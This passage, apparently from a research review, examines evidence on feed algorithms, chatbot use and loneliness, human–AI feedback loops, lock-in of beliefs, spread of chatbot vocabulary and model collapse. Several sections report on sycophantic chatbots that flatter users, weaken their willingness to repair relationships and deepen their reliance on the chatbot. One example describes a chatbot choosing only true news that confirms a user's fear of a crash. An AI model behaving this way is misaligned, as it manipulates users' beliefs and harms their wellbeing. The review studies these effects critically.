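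This is a problem for the proposal to stop a feed from adapting in twenty cities and compare them with twenty others. If the intraclass correlation were 0.01, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.09 s.d. or more, however many people answered the survey. Earlier surveys would help here too. If each city's average had a correlation of 0.9 with its average the year before, the smallest detectable effect would fall to about 0.04 s.d.

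The comparison with individual experiments is also a little unfair to community experiments, which may have a larger effect to detect. If friends double the effect, as they do in the example, it would be 0.06 s.d. instead of 0.03, and researchers would need about 26,000 people per group, a quarter as many.

### Twitter's long holdout

When Twitter introduced its algorithmic timeline in 2016, it kept a randomly chosen holdout group of about 1% of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) used this group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, to study how far politicians' tweets spread in 2020. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

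By 2020, the holdout's longest-standing members had gone without the algorithm for four years, so a survey could have picked up slow effects that a three-month experiment might miss. But Huszár and colleagues measured how many people saw the tweets, not what those people thought.

Long holdouts don't remove interference. People in Twitter's holdout followed accounts whose owners used the algorithm, and they read tweets by politicians who may have learned to write for the algorithm. In the friends example, nearly everybody's estimate would rise by 8 points, and the holdout group's would rise by 4 through conversation alone. The measured difference would be 4, the same as in the short experiment.

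A holdout that kept the old ranking but shared the main model would also miss the loss of variety. A separate model for the holdout would have to be trained on 1% of the data. The company has to give these users what it believes is a worse product for years, and those who stay may become less and less like those who leave.

### Australia's choice of feed

A change to a whole country's feeds reaches friends and many local creators at once. Australia is planning such a change. Its Parliament passed a new online safety law on 25 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). The law includes a government plan called "My Feed, My Way". Users will be able to keep personalised recommendations or choose a default feed drawn from accounts they follow, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026).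 Platforms can still decide the order of the posts, and the law doesn't make chronological feeds the default. The minister has announced a 12-month transition for the wider law. The vote gave her the power to specify which services must offer the choice, so users don't have it yet.

Researchers therefore have time to survey people before anything changes, and they should, because the comparison afterwards will be difficult. Australians who switch feeds will differ from those who don't. The same law requires platforms to address foreseeable risks of serious harm, so other parts of the apps may change in the same months. Many creators Australians follow have most of their audience elsewhere, and platforms may train their models on data from many countries. Comparing Australia with New Zealand would also be an experiment with only one community in each group.

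The notifications could provide a better comparison. Platforms will have to notify users about the choice, according to the government's release, *My feed, My Way*. If the rules let platforms notify some randomly chosen towns several months before others, researchers could compare everyone in the early towns with everyone in the later ones, whether or not they switched. Because the timing would be random, the two sets of towns should be similar in other respects.

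Many people may ignore the notification, which would make its effect hard to detect. Suppose it leads 20% of recipients to switch, and switching changes a person's attitudes by 0.03 s.d. The average change would be only 0.006 s.d. Even if the platforms randomised individuals, and friends did not influence each other, a study without an earlier survey would need about 436,000 people per group to detect it.

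Most experts would have preferred an opt-in law, in which recommendations are off unless the user asks for them, according to *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out* (Pearlman, 2026). That version would probably also have been much easier to evaluate, because people tend to keep the default. If it had moved 80% of users to the feed without recommendations, about 27,000 people per group would have been enough to evaluate it.

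## Trials and usage records of chatbot users

A chatbot writes a new answer each time, even to the same question, whereas a post is the same for every reader. Researchers can choose the model, its instructions and the topic, but not exactly what each participant will read. The model may also change during a study. For example, participants in a trial of ChatGPT in late April 2025 would have spent a few days talking to the sycophantic version that OpenAI then withdrew.

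Chatbot conversations are also private, so researchers can't look them up as they can posts on X. And it is hard to keep people off AI long enough to compare them with users. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), researchers asked 11 frequent users in South Korea to avoid chatbots for just four days, and told them in advance that they could quit if they felt unable to continue.

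### Nine ways of using ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known chatbot trial, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The trial had no group assigned to avoid AI. The researchers asked people to talk to ChatGPT, using the model GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They analysed 981 participants and more than 300,000 messages.

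Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine conditions, which combined three ways of talking to the chatbot (by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive "engaging" voice) with three kinds of topic. Some participants could discuss anything. Others got a daily personal prompt, such as what they were most grateful for, or a non-personal one, such as how historical events shaped modern technology. Participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes.

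Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which means excessive or compulsive use. These are the coefficients from their main analysis, with dashes where they reported no statistically significant difference:

| Comparison | Randomised? | Loneliness | Socialising | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
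| Neutral voice instead of text | Yes | −0.04 | – | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice instead of text | Yes | −0.03 | – | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | – | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| More time per day | No | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.04 |

Voice and topic had tiny effects on loneliness. People's loneliness at the start predicted their loneliness at the end far better than either did, with a coefficient of 0.88.

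The analysis adjusted for time spent, which weakens even the randomised comparisons. Voice led people to talk for longer, with users of the engaging voice averaging 6.16 minutes a day and text users 4.35. Comparing people who spent the same amount of time therefore undoes some of the randomisation.

Suppose chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Half of the participants have a bad month, which makes them lonelier and leads them to talk for two extra minutes a day. Using voice also adds two minutes. Text users then talk for 4 minutes a day in a good month and 6 in a bad one, while voice users talk for 6 and 8. Among people who talk for 6 minutes, every text user has had a bad month and no voice user has. Comparing only these people would make voice seem to prevent loneliness. Comparing everyone assigned to voice with everyone assigned to text would avoid this error.

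Dropout may have caused another imbalance. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* that the trial enrolled 2,539 people. The researchers excluded those who missed tasks or surveys or hardly used the chatbot, which left 981 (39%). At the start, 31.6% of the remaining people with personal topics said they would choose AI to discuss personal issues, compared with 20.2% of those with non-personal topics. With roughly 330 people per group, random assignment alone would rarely produce such a large gap.

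Shi and colleagues found that after 28 days, the share choosing AI had risen to 43.2% in the personal group and from 24.9% to 34.4% in the open-ended group, but had fallen slightly to 19.0% in the non-personal group. The difference between groups remained clear after they adjusted for starting preferences, in an analysis that did not adjust for time spent. In the personal group, the share who would choose a human fell from 82.6% to 72.3% (people could choose both). This is probably the trial's best evidence that talking to a chatbot about personal matters makes people want to do it again, although it covers only what people said they would do.

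### Loneliness and time spent

News coverage focused on the comparison between lighter and heavier users, the only one the researchers had not randomised. The Star's *Generative AI* (2025) reported that loneliness and dependency increase as people interact more with ChatGPT. Heavier users in the trial were lonelier at the end, but the chatbot may not have been the cause. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or a breakup may make someone both lonelier and more likely to use one. Fang and colleagues adjusted for loneliness at the start, which helps with people who were already lonely, but not with those who became lonely during the trial, for example after a breakup. Use was also fairly light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day overall and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user.

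Following people for longer doesn't solve the problem. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Their results suggest that loneliness leads people to seek companionship from chatbots and that this may make them lonelier, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*. That would be a feedback loop, but Folk and Dunn urged caution about their exploratory analyses. By contrast, *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that among people who kept using companion chatbots, the intensity of earlier use did not predict later well-being after accounting for earlier well-being (coefficient −0.02, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.09).

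The MIT trial had no group without a chatbot, so it also can't show whether using one at all makes people more or less lonely. On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialised slightly less, but Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of 486 American undergraduates, some of whom got a well-being app based on generative AI while the rest stayed on a waiting list for six weeks. Loneliness fell in both groups, probably because students were making friends as the semester went on, but it fell faster among those with the app. Without the waiting-list group, the researchers might have credited the app with the whole decline.

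### Telling people to use AI, or to stop

Since late 2025, researchers have run larger trials that randomise whether people use a chatbot. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked a random half of a sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. The sample had 12,365 people, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*.

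The people who talked to AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed than the control group, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated their conversations as pleasant, so a company that asked only whether users enjoyed each one would have missed the harm.

The harm could be small, because *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the trial's registration, reports that even a smaller sample could reliably detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. The researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them. The daily task may also have caused some of the harm, since people who have to discuss their personal lives every day might dwell on their problems whether they use a chatbot or a notebook.

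In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026), 296 first-semester university students texted a supportive chatbot, texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a brief journal entry each day for two weeks. Students were in a less negative mood after talking to the chatbot than after writing in the journal, but only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared a companion chatbot with word games for three weeks and found no significant effect on loneliness. Both trials were smaller than the French one and could easily have missed a small effect, so neither contradicts its result.

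In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 American ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for work and other practical tasks. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (the confidence interval is roughly 0.01 to 0.19), and that group also met more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of AI. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

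This is good evidence that even practical uses of AI can replace some human contact, but it has weaknesses. Participants knew they had given up AI, so their expectations may have affected the results, as in Project Mercury. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, while the one-day group could earn $5.71. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI when they weren't supposed to.

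Zhao and colleagues also found that loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, but it did not fall more among people who spent more time on AI each day. If time spent on AI made heavy users lonely, we might expect them to benefit most from stopping.

The French and American trials changed AI use in opposite directions, and loneliness also moved in opposite directions, which makes both results more believable. However, taking AI away from everyone could have a different effect from taking it away from some people, because one person's AI use can affect others (interference). If a whole office lost its chatbots, people who never thought of asking a colleague for help might still have colleagues asking them.

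The results also don't apply to every kind of chatbot. Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez (2026), in *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*, randomised access to an AI mental health app among 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe psychological distress. Over six months, access improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations. These women used an app made for treatment, while the French participants used general tools for daily chats about their lives, and the two kinds of product have different alternatives.

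### What conversation records contain

AI companies hold records of far more conversations than any trial could collect. Alongside the MIT trial, OpenAI automatically analyzed almost 40 million ChatGPT conversations, according to The Star. The researchers also surveyed users to compare what people said about ChatGPT with features of their conversations, according to the MIT Media Lab.

Companies can study conversations on this scale without having employees read them. In the MIT trial, one language model summarised each conversation in a sentence and another sorted the summaries into topics, so researchers could report the percentage of conversations on each topic. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers described a more elaborate system, Clio. Its models leave identifying details out of the summaries and group similar summaries together, and the system drops groups that contain too few users. Researchers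 could therefore report that many people ask about divorce without revealing anything about a particular marriage.

Usage records are good evidence of what people use chatbots for. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which the largest categories were practical guidance (28.8%), seeking information (24.4%) and writing (23.9%). Only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection.

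A small share of conversations can involve many people. Shi and colleagues cite figures showing that around 25% of people use AI for emotional support and that roughly 3% of conversations with general chatbots involve it. Both figures would be true if, for example, 100 people each had 100 conversations and 25 of them used 12 of theirs for emotional support, for a total of 300 conversations out of 10,000.

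If the share of emotional conversations doubled in a year, existing users might be confiding more, or new users who already wanted to confide in a chatbot might have joined. Following the same accounts over time would help separate these explanations.

Researchers can also use records to check what people say about themselves. Two weeks after the block ended in Zhao and colleagues' trial, the two-week group reported spending much less time on AI than the one-day group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, the groups did not differ significantly in messages, sessions or time. People may have overestimated how much they had changed, or the data may have been too noisy to show the change.

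Usage records don't cover what people do away from the chatbot. They might show that a man asked for a lentil soup recipe, but not that he would otherwise have phoned his mother for it. They also exclude people who don't use the chatbot, so they can't show what users would have done without it. A company could fill some of these gaps by giving a feature to randomly chosen users and surveying users who consent, but outsiders can do this only if the company gives them access.

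### When the chatbot picks the evidence

A chatbot can form a feedback loop with a user if her views shape its answers and its answers then strengthen her views. Even a perfectly logical user could fall into one, according to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). The chatbot can cause this with true examples alone, if it chooses ones that fit what she already suspects and she assumes they are a fair sample.

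Suppose Marta thinks there is a 20% chance of a crash, or odds of 1 to 4. She believes 80% of economic news would be bad if a crash were coming, and 40% otherwise. Each piece of bad news should double her odds (0.8 / 0.4), and each piece of good news should divide them by three (0.6 / 0.2).

In fact, no crash is coming. She asks a chatbot about her fears, and it gives her ten true pieces of news, eight of them bad. Her odds become

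1/4 × 2⁸ ÷ 3² ≈ 7.1

which is a probability of 88%. A fair sample would have contained about four bad pieces and six good ones, and would have lowered her estimate to about 0.5%.

This is only half of a feedback loop, because the chatbot would pick the same news however confident Marta became. To complete the loop, her new confidence would have to change what the chatbot tells her. At 88%, for instance, she might stop asking whether a crash is likely and start asking how much gold to buy. A chatbot that answered the second question would give her even less reason to doubt that a crash is coming.

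Dohnány and colleagues propose that such loops can reinforce harmful beliefs in vulnerable people and, in extreme cases, help bring on psychiatric symptoms. Researchers can test this framework, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### Twelve faces, happy or sad

The best-known experimental evidence on feedback loops between people and AI doesn't involve chatbots. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces in each set were, on average, more happy or more sad. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.

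The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and its output was "more sad" 65.3% of the time. A network trained on the correct answers showed hardly any bias, so the exaggeration came from the human data. People's answers were noisy, and when answers are hard to predict, a network can improve its score by choosing the more common one. In an extreme test, the researchers trained a network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it labeled every set "more sad".

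New participants then judged more sets. They gave their own answer to each one before seeing the network's. For comparison, the researchers ran a second chain in which people took the place of the network:

| Share of answers that were "more sad" | Chain with a network | Chain with people only |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Network or people who learned from the first group | 65.3% | 54.8% |
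| New participants, before seeing anyone's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New participants, while seeing those answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

By the last block of trials with the network, the new participants said "more sad" 61.4% of the time. They gave these answers before seeing the network's, so they must have learned its bias rather than copied its answers. When the researchers told people that the network's answers came from another person, they learned less of the bias.

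In a separate experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked 100 people to choose which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager's. After they saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, the share who chose a white man rose from 32.4% to 38.2%. The share didn't rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns.

People can also learn good judgement from AI. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. A biased algorithm influenced people just as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less. Users' own reports are therefore a poor measure of whether a chatbot has changed their views.

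These experiments provide strong evidence that bias can pass from people to a machine and back to people, and grow in the process. But Glickman and Sharot used new people at each stage and didn't train another network on the last group's answers. That network would have been trained on more biased data than the first, so it might well have been more biased, but nobody knows whether the bias would have kept growing or levelled off.

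### From one conversation to the next

In two later experiments with 1,604 people, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbot answers about personal conflicts. The sycophantic answers, which agreed with the user, made people less willing to take responsibility or repair the relationship and more trusting of the AI, according to the summary in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*. People who trust a chatbot more will presumably also consult it about later conflicts.

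Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal topics with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to a group without a chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much time with others. They also came closer to preferring AI to friends and family for advice.

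Participants with the sycophantic or neutral chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks went on, even though the researchers reset its memory after every conversation. The increase must therefore have come from changes in the participants or in what they wrote, not from the chatbot learning about them. An observer who saw only the rising scores could easily have attributed them to feedback.

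Shi and colleagues tested whether one conversation affects the next choice. In two experiments, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After five minutes of conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI in future, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Most of this gap came from people who became more willing to talk to a stranger after doing so. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of those assigned to an AI and 62% of those assigned to a person had chosen AI to begin with.

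People's choices could also change the model that everyone shares. When Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues let 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. A developer who trained on such choices would make the next model more agreeable, much as OpenAI did when it trained on thumbs-up ratings.

Researchers have therefore tested each part of the loop, but they haven't measured how much the complete loop adds for one person over time. They could measure this by comparing two versions of the same sycophantic chatbot. One would keep adjusting to the user's current opinion, and the other would answer as if she still held the opinion she gave on the first day. If people who started at 20 on the crash question averaged 35 after a month with the first version and 28 with the second, the chatbot's continuing adaptation would account for 7 points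 of the first group's 15-point change.

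## Changes across whole populations since generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had more than 100 million users within two months. Trials can compare people who use a chatbot with people who don't, but they can't show how a whole society has changed, because non-users also read text that AI helped to write. A comparison of 2021 with 2024 mixes the effects of AI with those of other events, because in those years many countries also lifted their pandemic restrictions, prices rose sharply and Twitter changed owners.

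Some researchers look for shifts on the exact dates when a site changed its model, since most other trends don't shift on those days. Others track words that chatbots favour and compare them with words that chatbots use at a normal rate.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that chatbots could leave a population permanently confident in a false belief. For example, 100 people and a chatbot might try to work out the average rent in a city. Every month, each person sees a few advertisements, which give an unbiased but noisy measurement. People tell the chatbot their estimates and how sure they are of them. The chatbot combines the estimates and tells everyone the result, which each person then combines with the advertisements she has seen.

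The user and the chatbot both mistakenly treat what the other tells them as independent evidence. If a woman tells the chatbot that rents average 1,200, the estimate it gives her already includes her own, but she takes it as confirmation. She then reports greater confidence, which the chatbot treats as new information.

The model describes trust with two numbers. λ1 is how much the chatbot trusts each person, and λ2 is how much each person trusts the chatbot. A trust of 1 means accepting the other's stated certainty at face value, and 0.1 means treating it as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence. If there are N agents, including the chatbot, the threshold is

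(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 = 1

We can see where this comes from by following one measurement. The chatbot gives it a weight of λ1 and passes it on to N − 1 people, who each give it a weight of λ1 × λ2. When they all report back, its weight in the chatbot becomes λ1 × (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. The round trip multiplies the weight by (N − 1) × λ1 × λ2. This factor is the strength of the loop, like *km* in the model of Marta's homepage.

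With 101 agents and both kinds of trust at 0.1, the strength is 1, so mutual trust above 0.1 crosses the threshold. With both at 0.2, the strength is 4, and after five round trips the measurement has about a thousand times its original weight. New advertisements enter at the ordinary weight and never gain as much weight as the earliest ones, so the errors in the earliest ones persist.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group's estimate converges on the truth if the strength is 1 or less, and that the probability of convergence on the truth is zero if the strength is greater than 1. In their simulations with a strength of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a wrong value.

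The proof doesn't show how wrong the group will be. If 100 people make independent measurements, their early errors mostly cancel, and the group could end up very confident in a figure that is only slightly off. The error could be larger if the first month's advertisements happened to come mostly from an expensive district. Without the loop, later advertisements would correct the estimate.

A chatbot with millions of users may not cross the threshold if its trust in each user shrinks as the group grows. If λ1 is 1/(N − 1), so that the chatbot divides its trust equally among its users, the strength of the loop is λ2, however many users there are. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people discount large groups in a similar way. They also note that fact-checking and anything a model learns independently of its users work against lock-in.

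They then used a small language model to simulate 100 people and the authority those people consulted. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people converged on views near one end of the scale. Because the same model simulated both the people and the authority, its own leanings may explain some of the agreement.

### Version changes on WildChat

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop among real people using WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a site that offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to record them. Their copy held 837,989 conversations by 167,062 users over about a year. For most of their analyses, they removed 97,809 conversations that looked like automated requests.

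A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and the researchers arranged 5.4 million of them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad themes near the trunk. Two closely related concepts share a small branch, while unrelated ones share only the whole tree. The researchers scored the variety of users' messages as

diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ smallest shared branch) ÷ log(tree size)

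where the average covers random pairs of concepts. In a tree of a million concepts, messages whose concepts all shared branches of a thousand would score 0.5. Messages about completely unrelated things would score 1. The main analysis used only the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

Qiu and colleagues expected diversity to fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4, but the diversity of moral and political concepts rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They also expected the trend to bend downward whenever the site switched to a new version of a model, because the new version would have been trained on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend bent significantly downward at all three switches they could test. Other diversity measures gave broadly similar results for two of the switches, but for the switch to GPT-3.5-turbo-0125, only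 two of the six measures showed a significant fall.

A bend on a particular date is better evidence than a gradual decline, because changes in fashion or in the news usually don't coincide with a software update. The researchers also followed the most active 1% of users, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six measures fell as users went through more switches, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. The decline in the main measure narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

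### What else could bend the trend

Two of the three versions have 25 January in their names. If the site adopted them at about the same time, a single outside event could explain both bends.

The mix of users may also have changed. Suppose ten people each ask about a different moral question, and then news of a better model attracts ten more who all want help with the same school essay on capital punishment. The questions would become less diverse even though nobody's interests had changed.

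*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) found that most of the change in how people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months in 2024 came from new users who behaved differently from the start. Simple look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. But the 11,905 users whom the study followed individually hardly changed their habits.

Hicke and Tomlinson also found that WildChat's users resembled Copilot's heaviest users, which weakens Qiu and colleagues' assumption that WildChat roughly represents ordinary use of ChatGPT. Following the same people through several switches helps rule out effects from a changing mix of users, but Qiu and colleagues' evidence from this approach is their weakest.

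The new model's style is harder to rule out. Users quote a chatbot's answers, argue with them and borrow their wording. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) examines how users and ChatGPT adapt to each other's language in WildChat conversations. If a new version raises the same few points in every discussion of abortion, users' follow-up questions will be about those points.

Diversity could then fall even if OpenAI had trained the new version on nothing that users wrote. A change in style might be expected to cause a sudden drop instead of a bend, but it could cause a bend if users took a while to adjust. Qiu and colleagues had no record of what data went into each version, so they couldn't distinguish this one-way influence of the model on people from a feedback loop.

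Users also learn how little they need to type. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The biggest change was a rise of 14.9 percentage points in the share of prompts that left the requested action unstated. Someone who used to write "please summarise this article about the death penalty" might now just paste the article. A measure based on the concepts in people's messages could pick up this change, though probably as a gradual trend.

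Even a real fall in this measure wouldn't show that people's beliefs had converged, because it is based on what they write about. Two users who take opposite sides on immigration can mention exactly the same concepts.

It isn't clear why diversity rose in some conversations with GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people were finding more uses for chatbots, and that users may have divided their work differently between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The second explanation wouldn't easily account for a lasting difference in moral and political topics. In a separate analysis, as people used the site more, light users' conversations became more varied and heavy users' became less varied. Some of the rise among light users may come from people quitting, since those who stay have probably found more to do with the chatbot.

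Researchers could test some of these explanations with little effort. Looking only at the opening message of each conversation would exclude replies to the chatbot's latest answer. A larger release of WildChat runs to July 2025 and covers several generations of models, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), so researchers could examine more switches between models. They would have to remove the large number of automated requests that Hicke and Tomlinson found in the later data.

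Separating feedback from style would need a company's help. The company could build two new versions of its model that differ only in whether they were trained on recent conversations, and assign users to them at random. Comparing the two groups over the same weeks would rule out outside events, new arrivals and general improvements to the model as causes of any difference. Surveying users at the start and end would show whether their opinions had converged as well as their topics.

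### Words that chatbots favour

Language is easier to track than belief because people leave a large record of it. Words that a chatbot uses unusually often can spread by adoption, when someone publishes text that AI wrote or edited, or by imitation, when people start using the words themselves. A closed feedback loop also requires a later model to train on the changed language and produce different output as a result.

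Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of the web pages that automated crawlers can reach contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. Software that detects AI text makes mistakes, so the researchers used old pages to help estimate how often it does. If a detector flags 3% of pages from 2019, for example, nearly all those flags must be wrong. The estimated share of pages with AI text was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites and 27.5% on the least linked, which include many small businesses and personal sites.

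An analysis of unusually frequent words implied that people had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts added in 2024 to PubMed, a medical research database, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, counted uses of 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial" and "ensure", in 3.8 million answers on 170 question-and-answer sites. From the second quarter of 2023, these words were about 14% more common than their earlier trend predicted. Liu also made 1,000 random lists of equally common words, and the biggest rise for any list was about 7%, so a general drift in vocabulary is unlikely to explain the increase.

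The words rose by about 29% relative to similar lists on the third of sites where people edited answers least, but didn't rise on the most heavily edited third. The same pattern appeared in answers that nobody had edited, so editors deleting the words can't be the only cause. People on sites where answers were often edited may have used AI less, but Liu couldn't observe who used it. Many of the sites had also announced rules against AI-generated answers, but Liu had no record of which sites had done so and couldn't tell whether the rules worked.

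The change extends beyond English. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) had a GPT model complete news sentences from 2020 and 2021, compared its endings with the ones journalists had written, and picked the 20 words the model overused most in each language. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common in the news on average, while words the model had used at a normal rate became 4.5% less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in 8.

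It is hard to tell from writing alone whether a journalist pasted in a chatbot's word or picked it up and used it herself. Speech makes the two easier to separate. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found that words typical of language models were becoming more common in machine-learning conference talks as well as papers. But speakers often prepare their talks in writing, perhaps with a chatbot's help.

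In *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) transcribed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation that a classifier had labelled unscripted. For each word they studied, they built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other words whose frequency followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. They chose these other words from those that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses.

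In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than its synthetic control 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%). Of the 36 words that GPT models favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in earlier months and found no similar rise. "Delve" was also more common than its synthetic control in education podcasts (by about 32%), business podcasts (31%) and a general sample of podcasts (only 9%), but it was 7% less common in sports podcasts.

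A randomised experiment with 496 people supports imitation as an explanation. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms for things in the pictures, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, though only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The test came so soon after the game that it can't show how long the habit lasts.

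This is strong evidence that people pick up words from chatbots, but it isn't evidence of a closed loop. The history of "delve" is evidence against one. Its use in podcasts peaked around mid-2024 and then fell, ending 15% below the synthetic control in science and technology. By then people had learned to recognise it as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it less. A model that simply learned from the public's growing use of "delve" would have used it more. Words that attracted less attention, such as "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed common, so a loop could form more easily around them.

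Feedback might also pass through the people who rate chatbots' answers. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes research that traces the words that models use unusually often to training on human feedback. If raters come to like the style they see in chatbots' answers, the next model will score higher for using it, even if its developer removes all AI text from the web data.

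Evidence that writing has become more alike wouldn't show that retraining was the cause. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) simulated 100 authors who had help from a shared model, and their language became less varied even when the model never changed. Updating the model on their new writing reduced the variety faster and further, and only this extra reduction would be an effect of feedback.

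### When models train on models

A loop can also form in the training data without anyone imitating a chatbot. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on text from an earlier version of itself, then repeated the process. The model got worse with each generation, which they called model collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) lists the sources of error they identified: each model is trained on only a finite sample, can't represent every pattern in it, and learns imperfectly even the patterns it could represent.

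Sampling error alone can remove rare features of text. Suppose a regional word appears in one document in a thousand, and a model reproduces it at exactly that rate. If the next model trains on 1,000 documents generated by the first, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case, the next model never learns it, and neither will any model that trains only on its output. Common words almost always survive, so the text becomes more ordinary with each generation.

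Real developers can keep their human text. Suppose a developer keeps 1,000 human documents and adds 1,000 AI-written ones each generation. After nine generations, only a tenth of the collection is human-written, but it still contains the regional word. *Position* (2025) argues that when data accumulate like this, a model's error probably won't grow without limit, even as the human share shrinks towards zero.

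*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves a result of this kind under standard statistical assumptions, provided the amount of data grows slowly with the number of generations. It also constructs artificial cases outside those assumptions in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. Keeping human data is therefore a good precaution, but it doesn't guarantee that models will avoid collapse.

Other researchers are less optimistic. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites an argument that accumulating data only delays collapse, and theoretical work in which collapse persists when developers mix real and synthetic data. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained with 10% fresh real data in each generation still drifted away from the original data.

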